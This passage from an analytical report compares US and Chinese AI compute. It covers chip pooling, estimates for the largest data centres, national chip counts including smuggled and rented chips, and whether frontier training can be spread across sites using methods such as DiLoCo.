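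In the scenario, China begins to pool its chips in 2026 and eventually puts 10 of its 15 percentage points into one project, which is less complete pooling than Dean assumes. The leading American company has 15 to 20%. The calculation can be written as:

ratio of largest efforts = national ratio × largest effort's share of US compute ÷ largest effort's share of Chinese compute

If the US has 75% of the world's compute and China has 15%, the US has a fivefold national lead. But if the leading American project has 20% of the world's compute (27% of the US total) and the leading Chinese project has 10% (67% of China's total), the American project has only twice as much compute as the Chinese one. If the American project has only 15% of the world's compute, it has 1.5 times as much.

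The AI Futures Project considers these assumptions generous to China. They are that the United States will keep enforcing its chip controls poorly, that China will centralise almost all its compute within about a year, and that American companies will stay separate. If any of these is wrong, the American lead grows.

The reply also argues that China's larger supply of researchers couldn't make up the difference, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In the group's model, multiplying the research workforce by a thousand, with every added worker as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold, so a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would make little difference. This modeled result depends on how tightly compute limits research, but it explains why the group puts so much weight on the compute of one project.

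The argument depends heavily on timing. The AI Futures Project accepts that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came in the 2030s, when it might make advanced chips in large numbers. Someone who appears to be one of the forecasters wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* that China has "a very serious chance of overtaking the US" after 2030.

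Newer estimates are more favourable to the United States. In October 2026 Parrack estimated that the US had about nine times as much compute as China. If compute were as concentrated as in *Why America Wins*, the largest American effort would then be 3.6 times the size of a pooled Chinese one. At that ratio, any American developer with more than a ninth of US compute would have more than all of China.

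Parrack also estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart today. If both figures are right, the Chinese laboratory already has about two and a half times as large a share of its country's compute as the American laboratory does. China's compute would then be more concentrated than America's even without a national project, and China would have less to gain from one.

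Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research is hard to divide into many parallel parts. This speedup is close to the square root of the compute ratio. If the same relationship held for the twofold lead in "AI 2027", the leading American project would do research only about 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese one.

### What the largest project leaves out

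In Dean's forecast, the five American developers together have 65% of the world's AI compute, and the largest has 20%. The looser measure counts only the largest, but the other four also benefit the country because they try different methods and can keep working when one developer has setbacks. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026. If the country had only a single national project, a similar setback would delay its whole effort.

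The United States could also respond by combining its developers' compute. Under Dean's forecast, OpenAI and Google would have three times the compute of the Chinese project if they merged their efforts. A comparison that assumes only China will combine its developers therefore depends on a prediction about politics.

That prediction is uncertain on the Chinese side too. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because Beijing's policy encourages them to. A national project would compete with those aims. If 90% of China's compute went to AGI development, only about 1.3% of the world's compute would remain for China's other AI uses. Heim's argument gives the most weight to the capacity for those uses.

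A government can order companies to hand over their chips, but engineers still have to make the chips work together. China's fleet mixes several generations of Nvidia chips with domestic ones. DeepSeek's researchers found that a Huawei Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire. Suppose a project combines 100,000 of each. Their individual performance adds up to that of 160,000 H100s. But if every chip gets an equal share of each training step, the H100s have to wait for the Ascends, and the cluster performs like 120,000 H100s. Engineers can reduce the loss by giving the slower chips less to do, but then they have to write and maintain software for two very different kinds of hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

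Different kinds of chip could instead do separate jobs, with the H100s training the model and the Ascends running experiments or generating data. The project would then have most of the 160,000 by the looser measure, but only 100,000 for its largest training run.

Pooling would also be hard to detect, because an order giving one developer control of chips in fifty existing data centres would not change how those buildings look to satellites. Moving a million chips to one campus would be visible, since it would take new buildings and a great deal of cooling equipment.

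## How large the gap is on each measure

In November 2026 Cottier and Bye estimated how much compute Huawei has at its campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They had no chip count for the site, so they estimated its cooling capacity, then its power and finally its number of chips.

### From cooling equipment to chips at Horinger

Cottier and Bye estimated from the cooling units visible in satellite images that four buildings on the campus can support 286 megawatts of IT power. One had not yet opened. Epoch AI estimates 170 megawatts for the other three by assuming that 76% of their rack space is in use, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone.

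To estimate the number of chips from the power, Cottier and Bye assumed that each building holds the mix of chips that Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. A 910C counts as 0.76 H100e and a 910B as about a third, so the total is close to the published figure of 81,000 H100e. As a check, they calculated that Horinger would have taken about 11% of all the 910Cs sold, which they consider plausible.

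At the time of the comparison, Colossus 2 had 1,112,000 H100e, about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. But the 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, which would put the ratio between 8 and 31. Epoch AI notes that the American figure is firmer because SpaceX gave the number of chips in a filing to US regulators.

In IT power the gap was only 5.6 times, because Huawei's chips do less arithmetic per watt.

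### Is Horinger China's largest site?

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another campus in Inner Mongolia, run by the Chinese data-centre company VNET, with an estimated 123,000 H100e. Colossus 2's lead falls from 14 times to 9 times when compared with this site. VNET says the campus focuses on large language models and handles training-related work. Epoch AI thinks ByteDance may own and use the chips but calls this speculative.

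The estimate for Ulanqab also assumes that the chips are Ascend 910Cs. Reaching 123,000 H100e would take about 160,000 of them, which is 18% of the 907,000 that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. If the tenant installed other chips, the figure could be very different.

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's campus at Wuhu, in eastern China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e because it revised its assumptions about which chips the site has, according to its *AI data centers updates* (2026). Its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch AI had previously assumed that the site had about 100,000 Ascend 910Cs. The new estimate has only 23,000, along with other Huawei chips and about 84,000 Nvidia H20s. The H20s are nearly half of the chips but add only about 12,500 H100e, a figure that understates their value for inference.

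Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei is another candidate. In June 2026, Epoch AI put it at about 130,000 H100e from January. But Cottier and Bye reviewed the main contenders in November and found only Ulanqab and Wuhu likely to match or exceed Horinger. Epoch AI has therefore probably lowered its estimate for Zhangbei since June. Using 130,000 would barely change the ratio.

The developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) reportedly has a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips. Filled with chips, it would be far larger than Ulanqab. But at about 1.5 kilowatts per Ascend 910C, a gigawatt of IT power would take about 670,000 chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2025. The article concludes that China can build a one-gigawatt data centre much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

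Epoch AI may also have missed a larger Chinese site, in which case the gap would be smaller. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures from an older Epoch AI dataset as lower bounds.

The American record has meanwhile risen again. Epoch AI's latest list of AI data centres puts Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 megawatts, making it 12 times the size of Ulanqab and 18 times the size of Horinger.

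### The largest sites to 2028

Ulanqab reached 123,000 H100e in December 2025, when its fourth building opened, and has not grown since. The largest American site had 470,000 H100e at the end of that month, less than four times Ulanqab's total. The American record more than tripled over the next eleven months. So the ratio between the largest sites depends heavily on the date and will probably keep jumping as new buildings open.

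| Date | Largest American site | H100e | Ulanqab, H100e | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 | 123,000 | 3.8 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 123,000 | 12 |
| October 2027 (projected) | Google Goodnight | 2,000,000 | 388,000 | 5.2 |
| January 2028 (projected) | Meta Hyperion | 3,700,000 | 388,000 | 9.5 |

Ulanqab is due to reach 388,000 H100e in autumn 2027, when Epoch AI expects nine buildings to be running. The American record passed that level in late 2025, so on this schedule China would be a little under two years behind. Epoch AI also says the nine buildings might be finished in late 2027 or early 2028.

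The projection seems to assume that Ulanqab will keep using 910Cs. The site would then need about 510,000 of them, more than half of all 910Cs sold by March 2026, and one customer may not be able to get that many. The new buildings could use better chips instead, in which case the projected 388,000 would be too low.

Horinger should reach about 104,000 H100e in December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. The later increase comes from a building that can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI again assumes that 76% of the space will be full. The projection implies that each chip is worth about 0.5 H100e, less than a 910C. The campus could eventually have 50 buildings, according to one report that Epoch AI has not confirmed. Wuhu should grow to 151,000 H100e.

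DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report. At 0.5 H100e each, they would total about 80,000 H100e, roughly what Horinger has today. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them. The target for the whole project is about a gigawatt of power, so it could later become much larger than Horinger.

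Projections for American sites can change too. In October 2026 Epoch AI reduced its projection for a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e. The site would still be larger than Goodnight if it opened in November 2027 as planned.

China may be closer in electric power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as the largest planned site, at 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The 700 megawatts planned for Ulanqab, China, is nearly a third of that.

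### Counting China's chips by source

Based on a count of supply, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100e, including chips acquired up to about the end of 2025. A companion article's estimate, based on demand, was nearly the same.

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
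| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The legal imports came in stages, as Nvidia adapted its chips to each new set of US rules. China bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022. For the next year it could buy the A800 and H800, which had slower connections to other chips but nearly full arithmetic speed. The H20 followed, and by April 2025 China had bought about 1.5 million of them. H20s make up three quarters of the legally imported chips and slightly less than half of their total computing power, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e).

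ChinaTalk is most confident about these purchases because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Smuggling is much harder to estimate. For 2024, ChinaTalk adopted a CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips. For 2025, it ran a simulation that drew thousands of random values for each unknown quantity, which gave a median of 312,000 H100e. News of an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Supermicro had raised that median by 30%, from 240,000.

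Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 higher, at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates the total in two ways. Adding up the chips that indictments and press investigations reported missing from legitimate supply chains, with an allowance for undetected cases, gives about 530,000. Multiplying the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell gives about 700,000.

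The largest unknown in the diversion estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% possible. Some of the allegations may be false, and some chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI's figure is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were new, powerful ones such as the B200. Trade records provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

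Huawei accounted for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. Nine smaller makers, led by Alibaba's chip division T-Head, supplied the other 204,000 H100e. Epoch AI found that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power, at least on rated speed.

The overall range of 1.8 to 4.8 million is probably too wide. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four lower limits and the four upper limits, and all four estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. But the ranges can't account for a source that ChinaTalk missed, and ChinaTalk claims confidence only "within an order of magnitude".

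Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million H100e inside China. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* gives a much lower figure of about 1.16 million for Chinese companies at the end of 2025. The difference comes almost entirely from what each count includes. Removing the smuggled chips and the nine smaller Chinese makers from ChinaTalk's total also brings it down to 1.16 million. The two counts aren't independent, since ChinaTalk took much of its data from Epoch AI. Using Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate in place of ChinaTalk's raises the total inside China to about 2 million.

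### American and world totals

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about a fifth of these were not yet running, because chips take time to install. ChinaTalk also counted chips acquired rather than chips in operation, so the totals are reasonably comparable.

American cloud companies owned about 80% of the chips sold, or 16 million H100e, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Epoch AI attributes 71% of the world's AI compute to five companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The gap by ownership is eight- or ninefold, with 16 million H100e for the United States and between 1.8 and 2 million for China. It is nearly fourteenfold if China's total is put at 1.16 million, a figure that leaves out smuggled chips.

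Some American-owned chips are in other countries. Epoch AI's chip-import database, updated on 12 November 2026, groups compute by location rather than by owner. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, a ratio of about seven to one. Ten per cent of 20 million is 2 million, which matches the higher estimate for chips inside China.

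The gap has probably grown during 2026. World computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI, and China's capacity would have to grow as fast to keep its 10% share. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. In the third quarter alone, the American chip company Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s, as much as all the compute inside China at the end of 2025.

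Many reports still use the older shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China, a fivefold gap. These date from spring 2025 and come from a dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled from public information on over 500 AI supercomputers. That dataset covered only systems the researchers could find, while the newer one is meant to cover all chips, so the rise from a fivefold to a sevenfold gap doesn't show that China fell further behind.

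### Official Chinese figures

Chinese officials usually give the country's compute in exaflops (EFLOPS), each a billion billion arithmetic operations per second. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official figure of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, measured with 16-bit numbers. The market research firm IDC expected 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of the year. But a reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that put the end-of-2025 figure at 1,590 EFLOPS, over 50% more than IDC projected.

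An H100 does about one thousandth of an EFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, so 1,590 EFLOPS would equal about 1.6 million H100s. This looks close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but that may be a coincidence, because the figure the reader quoted has no number format. If it refers to 8-bit operations, or to the "sparse" speeds on Nvidia's data sheets, it would equal only about 800,000 H100s. If it refers to 32-bit operations, which are slower, it would equal many more than 1.6 million.

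It is also unclear which machines the officials count. An official total could leave out smuggled chips, or include older hardware that Epoch AI would not class as AI accelerators. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) gives an official target of 105 EFLOPS of AI compute for 2025, but its list of Chinese projects adds up to more than 750 EFLOPS of projected capacity. Faster construction alone can hardly explain a sevenfold difference. The target may cover a narrower class of computing, and the list includes projects that had only been announced.

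Official figures could still be useful for tracking growth if officials counted the same things each time. The doubling from 788 to 1,590 EFLOPS in six months suggests either extraordinarily fast construction or a change in what they count. None of these figures should be used to calculate a ratio with an American total in H100e.

### Chips rented abroad

More than a third of ChinaTalk's total is chips in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely. Most are in Southeast Asia, where ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all have projects. ChinaTalk added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, then increased the result to allow for contracts it had not found. The four largest American cloud providers would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese companies.

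By ownership, the United States has 16 million H100e and China has 1.8 million, a ratio of almost nine. If the rented chips, about a million H100e, are counted as Chinese instead of American, the totals become 15 million and 2.8 million, and the ratio falls to just over five. The ratio would be slightly higher if companies from other countries own some of the rented chips, because fewer would then be subtracted from the American total.

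ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because signals take too long to travel. The reader who raised the official figure disagreed and suggested that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are the greater obstacle. The reader seems right about distance when the rented chips are in one large cluster. Distance is a problem when chips in Malaysia have to work in step with chips in China, but a developer can train a whole model in Malaysia and send only the finished weights home.

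Rented chips could therefore change the comparison of largest sites too. Epoch AI's June data list the DayOne Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia, with 280,000 H100e in January 2026 and a projected 490,000 by October. The data don't include its owner or users. If one Chinese developer rented the entire campus, it would have four times as much compute in one place as at Ulanqab, and Colossus 2 would be only three times larger. This is an upper limit, since several customers may share the site.

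When Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate in April 2026, US rules generally allowed cloud companies to rent out restricted chips located outside China to Chinese customers, as long as they screened the customers against sanctions lists and observed limits on the end use. A new US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

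The rule doesn't affect the number of chips inside China or the number that Chinese companies own there, but it could reduce the compute those companies have access to by up to a third. If the US government refused every licence and Chinese companies lost all their rented chips, the ratio by access would rise from about five back to almost nine. The actual rise will depend on how many licences the government grants and whether it can identify the customers. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access.

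### The ratios side by side

The table uses figures from the end of 2025 where possible, because the best counts of China's chips end then. The row for one developer uses Parrack's estimate from the previous section. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, almost as much as ChinaTalk counted inside China.

| Measure | Date | United States | China | Ratio |
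|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site | December 2025 | 470,000 H100e | 123,000 H100e | 3.8 |
| Largest site | November 2026 | 1,475,000 H100e | 123,000 H100e | 12 |
| Largest site, by IT power | November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 221 MW | 5.6 |
| National total by owner, without smuggled chips | End of 2025 | 16 million H100e | 1.16 million H100e | 14 |
| National total by owner, with smuggled chips | End of 2025 | 16 million H100e | 1.8–2 million H100e | 8–9 |
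| National total by location | Since 2022 | 72% of world | 10% of world | 7 |
| National total by access, with rented chips | End of 2025 | 15 million H100e | 2.8 million H100e | 5 |
| One leading developer | October 2026 | n/a | n/a | 3.5 |

At the end of 2025, the gap between the two countries' largest sites was smaller than the gap on any national measure. If China's chips were unusually scattered, one would expect it to be larger. China's reputation for scattered compute comes partly from the number of its projects. According to Strider and SCSP, China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024.

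China's compute was about twice as concentrated as America's, measured by the largest site's share of the national total. If 72% of the world's 20 million H100e was in the United States, the American total was about 14.4 million, and New Carlisle, the largest American site, had 3.3% of it. Ulanqab, the largest Chinese site, had between 6 and 7% of the compute inside China.

The same calculation for November 2026 is rougher. If world compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it had reached about 48 million H100e by then, with about 35 million in the United States. Colossus 2 would have 4.3% of the American total. Huawei's 910C sales in early 2026 added about 200,000 H100e a quarter to China's total. If that continued, and smuggling continued at its 2025 rate, China would have had around 3 million H100e by November. Ulanqab would have about 4% of that, nearly the same share as Colossus 2. The estimate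 leaves out any new legal imports, which would lower Ulanqab's share.

Including the next-largest sites gives a similar result. Ulanqab, Horinger, Wuhu and another Ulanqab campus, run by Envision, together have about 305,000 H100e, or 10% of that Chinese total. The four largest American sites have about 4.1 million, or 12% of the American total. Any large Chinese site that Epoch AI has missed would raise the Chinese percentage. China's largest sites hold about the same share of national computing power as the largest American sites do, so they are smaller mainly because China has fewer chips.

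## Whether a frontier training run needs a single site

Colossus 2 has about 12 times as much compute as the largest known Chinese site, but this gap limits what China can train only if a training run has to fit on one site. Google trained its first Gemini model across several sites in 2023, so even a leading model doesn't strictly need a single site. Splitting a run can slow training or reduce the model's quality, by an amount that depends mainly on how often the chips have to exchange data and how much they send each time.

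### Exchanges inside a building and between sites

Developers divide the work of training in several ways at once. In tensor parallelism, a few chips split a single matrix multiplication. Each chip calculates part of the result, and the chips have to combine their parts before the next step can begin. This happens several times in every layer of the network.

Distance quickly makes that impossible. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre in optical fibre. Suppose a model needs 400 of these exchanges to process one portion of data. The signals spend 20 microseconds in transit if the chips are 10 metres apart, and 2 seconds if they are 1,000 km apart. A cable with more capacity doesn't help, because light travels through it no faster.

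Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a rack or a small group of racks. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes its Fairwater data centres, where each rack holds 72 Nvidia chips. Each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with the others in its rack, 18 times as much as with chips elsewhere in the building. Microsoft built Fairwater on two storeys to shorten the cables between racks.

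Pipeline parallelism divides a model by its layers. One group of chips runs the first layers and passes its results to the group that runs the next ones. The groups exchange data only at the boundaries between sets of layers, so this method can use slower links than tensor parallelism. But every portion of data has to pass forward through all the groups and then back, and long delays leave some groups idle. Developers usually keep pipeline parallelism inside one site too.

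Data parallelism, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model, needs far fewer exchanges. The groups combine their corrections, called gradients, only once per batch, which is the data that all the copies together process before the weights change. A batch can take several seconds, long enough for light to cross the United States and back many times.

Data parallelism works between distant sites if the exchange is short compared with the batch:

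synchronisation time = fibre delay + data sent ÷ bandwidth

An ordinary business internet connection fails this test badly. A connection with a speed of 10 gigabits per second and a delay of 0.1 seconds takes one second to send the gradients of a model with 560 million weights, at 16 bits per weight. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, so sending its gradients over the same connection would take about 18 minutes per batch.

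### A design for 10 gigawatts

The result is very different with dedicated fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) models a hypothetical 10-gigawatt pretraining run. The run would use about 3.7 million Nvidia chips, or over 9 million H100e, roughly six times the compute of Colossus 2 today. Epoch AI placed the data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connected them with a 4,800 km ring of fibre.

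The imaginary model has 72 trillion weights and uses 4 trillion of them for each token (a short piece of text, often part of a word). It trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of batches | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
| Time per batch | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Fibre delay | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds | 0.024 seconds |
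| Data sent | 72 trillion weights × 16 bits | 1.15 petabits |
| Sending time | 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second | 0.19 seconds |
| Synchronisation time | 0.024 + 0.19 seconds | about 0.22 seconds |

Synchronisation takes about 4.5% as long as the batch, just under Epoch AI's limit of 5%. At worst, it would add five days to the 100-day run. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because the chips can send some gradients while still calculating others.

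A network carrying six petabits per second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that laying the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion and filling them with chips another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 1% to the construction cost.

The sites in this design are all large. Based on the power figures, the average site would have about 400,000 H100e, and the smallest would have about 280,000, more than twice as much as Ulanqab. The design shows that a developer could replace one gigantic campus with 23 very large ones, but it is much weaker evidence that a developer could join hundreds of small data centres.

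### Critical batch size

The whole design depends on a batch of 1.1 billion tokens. A larger batch gives the chips more work between exchanges, but the extra data eventually stops helping, so a developer can't solve every networking problem by making batches bigger.

Each batch of training data provides an estimate of how to change the model's weights. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, and enlarging the batch improves it noticeably. Once the estimate is fairly accurate, doubling the batch hardly improves it, so the model still needs almost as many updates as before, and each update takes twice as much computing. The critical batch size is the point where these diminishing returns become severe.

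Batch size also determines how long the chips can work before they have to communicate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use, so:

time per batch = 6 × weights in use × tokens per batch ÷ (combined chip speed × utilisation)

With the 10-gigawatt cluster at 30% utilisation, this gives the same 4.8 seconds. If the developer doubled the number of chips without changing the batch size, computing time would fall to 2.4 seconds. Synchronisation would still take 0.22 seconds, which is 9% of the computing time.

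DeepSeek trained V3 with batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the imaginary run had to use batches that small, it would need about 32 million updates, and each batch would take only 0.27 seconds. Synchronisation could then add up to 80 days to the 100-day run. More fibre would reduce the sending time, but the fibre delay alone would be 9% of the time per batch, and removing it would require moving the sites closer together.

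Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from published experiments, which suggest that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. If that holds, a run with 100 times as much data can use batches 10 times as large but needs 10 times as many updates. To finish in the same number of days, it must complete each update in a tenth of the time. Synchronous training over long distances therefore gets harder as runs grow.

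Smaller runs need much less bandwidth. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew, has 2 trillion weights and trained on over 30 trillion tokens. With DeepSeek's batch size, a 100-day run on 30 trillion tokens would take 18 seconds per batch. A connection of about 36 terabits per second, less than a fifth of MAREA's capacity, would keep synchronisation within 5% of that time.

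### Synchronising less often

The other solution is to exchange data less frequently. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, came from Google DeepMind researchers in 2023. Each group of chips starts with the same weights and trains its own copy on different data for many steps without contacting the others. The groups then compare how far their weights have moved, and average the changes. In the simplest version, the update is:

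θ(new) = θ(old) + η × (1/R) × Σ [θᵢ − θ(old)]

Here θ(old) denotes the weights that the groups started from, θᵢ denotes the weights that group i has after its own training, R is the number of groups, and η controls the size of the combined step. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two groups move it to 1.10 and 1.04. The average change is 0.07, so if η is 1, both groups continue from 1.07. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which adds part of the previous changes to each new one.

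If the groups take 30 steps between exchanges, they exchange data one thirtieth as often as in ordinary data parallelism. But their copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and the average of those copies may be worse than a single model trained by all the chips together. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* that quality falls as developers add groups or let them train alone for longer, even when total computing stays the same.

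The same researchers tested a remedy they call IsoLoCo. A combined update usually changes the weights strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. IsoLoCo gives all these directions the same strength, so that a few don't dominate. With up to 128 groups, it consistently outperformed DiLoCo and recovered much of the lost quality. This evidence is early, because the models had at most a billion weights and developers would want to use the method on models hundreds of times larger.

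The number of groups isn't much of an obstacle for a developer with a few big sites, but it matters more for one that hopes to use a hundred small ones.

### Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

Even with DiLoCo, the groups have to wait for one another when they exchange data, so if one site fails, all the others stop. In April 2026 Google researchers removed the need to wait with a method described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026).

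The method divides the chips into independent groups called learners. A separate program, the synchroniser, keeps the shared version of the model and runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. At each of 24 steps, it collects one piece of the model from the learners, combines their changes and sends back the result, while the learners carry on training. Spreading the exchange over 24 steps also avoids a burst of traffic.

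The synchroniser can proceed once a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have replied. In most of the experiments the quorum was one. If there is time to spare, the synchroniser waits briefly for others. A learner that has processed more data, and more data per step, gets more weight in the average. A learner that has failed gets no weight, and after a long absence it copies a recent version of the model from another learner before it rejoins.

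In a test that combined two generations of Google's chips, the slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added further random differences in speed. When the synchroniser waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With a quorum of one, this rose to 100%, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the synchroniser often merged the work of only one learner. Adding the brief wait brought the score back to 37.0 and kept the chips fully busy. This is encouraging for anyone with a mixed collection of chips, although the two types in the test came from the same company and used the same software.

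### Simulated failures and real training

Google's best-known numbers for Decoupled DiLoCo come from a simulation of hardware failures in which each chip fails once a year on average. In a cluster of 2.4 million chips, one would fail every 13 seconds, and reorganising the remaining chips takes tens of seconds. The table gives the share of the cluster's time that would go to useful training.

| Learners | 150,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
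|---|---|---|
| 1, unable to continue without the failed chips | 72% | 18% |
| 1, able to continue without them | 88% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 54% |
| 8 | 98% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |

With 16 learners, each one has 150,000 of the 2.4 million chips, so it is interrupted about as often as a single cluster of that size. This is why the 86% in the bottom row is close to the 88% for one learner with 150,000 chips. The advantage doesn't depend on how far apart the learners are, so a developer might divide a very large campus into learners just to cope with hardware failures. Software written for that purpose would also make it easier to add chips at another site.

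The simulated gain is much smaller at the size of current runs, from 88% to 99% at 150,000 chips. It also depends on the failure rate the researchers chose. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), makes the contrast look larger by comparing 88% with 27%. The 27% is for a cluster of 1.2 million chips that has to stop after every failure. One that can continue without the failed chips reaches 58%.

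The researchers did a real run across the United States, training a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners in the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains. The connections carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, but training went about as fast as it did with all the learners in one data centre.

Douillard and colleagues report that ordinary data parallelism was more than 20 times slower over the same connections. By the formula for synchronisation time, sending 12 billion weights at 5 gigabits per second takes 38 seconds. Nobody planning to use ordinary data parallelism would choose such slow connections, and they call the comparison "somewhat contrived". A fairer test would compare Decoupled DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism over a network like the one in Epoch AI's design.

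The researchers published only speed results for this run across four regions. The evidence on quality comes from other models, with up to 9 billion weights. At 9 billion, Decoupled DiLoCo scored an average of 68.0 on language tests, against 67.8 for ordinary data parallelism. On image tests it scored 55.3, against 56.2. The image gap was larger for a model with 5 billion weights, at 47.2 against 49.3, but it almost disappeared when the researchers trained a model of that size on a trillion tokens. This is a good sign for the method, because frontier runs use far more data than that.

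A leading model such as DeepSeek's V3 is 75 times larger than a model with 9 billion weights. The best evidence at an intermediate size may be Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that Lidin and colleagues trained over the internet in 2026 with a related method. Douillard and colleagues found that their method performed better relative to ordinary training as models grew, but nobody has published a frontier model trained this way.

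In another test, a run borrowed spare chips for part of the time. When four extra learners joined the original four for half of the computing, training took 25% less time. With ordinary data parallelism, the same extra chips made the run 2% slower, because copying the model to them and exchanging gradients over greater distances took time. If this works for larger models, a developer could use idle chips at other sites without reserving them for a whole run.

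### The limits of long-distance fibre

Decoupled DiLoCo greatly reduces the network a developer would have to build. For a model with 5 billion weights at eight sites, the researchers calculated that ordinary data parallelism needs 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while their method needs 0.84 if it also shortens each number from 16 bits to 4. The same reduction would bring the 6 petabits per second in Epoch AI's design down to about 25 terabits, an eighth of MAREA's capacity.

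Numbers can be shortened only to a point before a model's error rises sharply. In a model with 2 billion weights, shortening the numbers from 16 bits to 4 raised the error by only 0.09%, but shortening them to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, November 2026) examined what training requires of the fibre. Telecom companies design long links to be free of errors 99.999% of the time. In Reddy's simulations, training could miss 2% of its exchanges and use 5 bits per number without losing much quality. Over 1,000 km, one wavelength could then carry 158 billion numbers per second, three times as many as with 16 bits. Sending an update for a trillion-weight model would take about 6 seconds on one wavelength, and about 0.1 seconds on a pair of fibres carrying 64 wavelengths, the number in Epoch AI's design.

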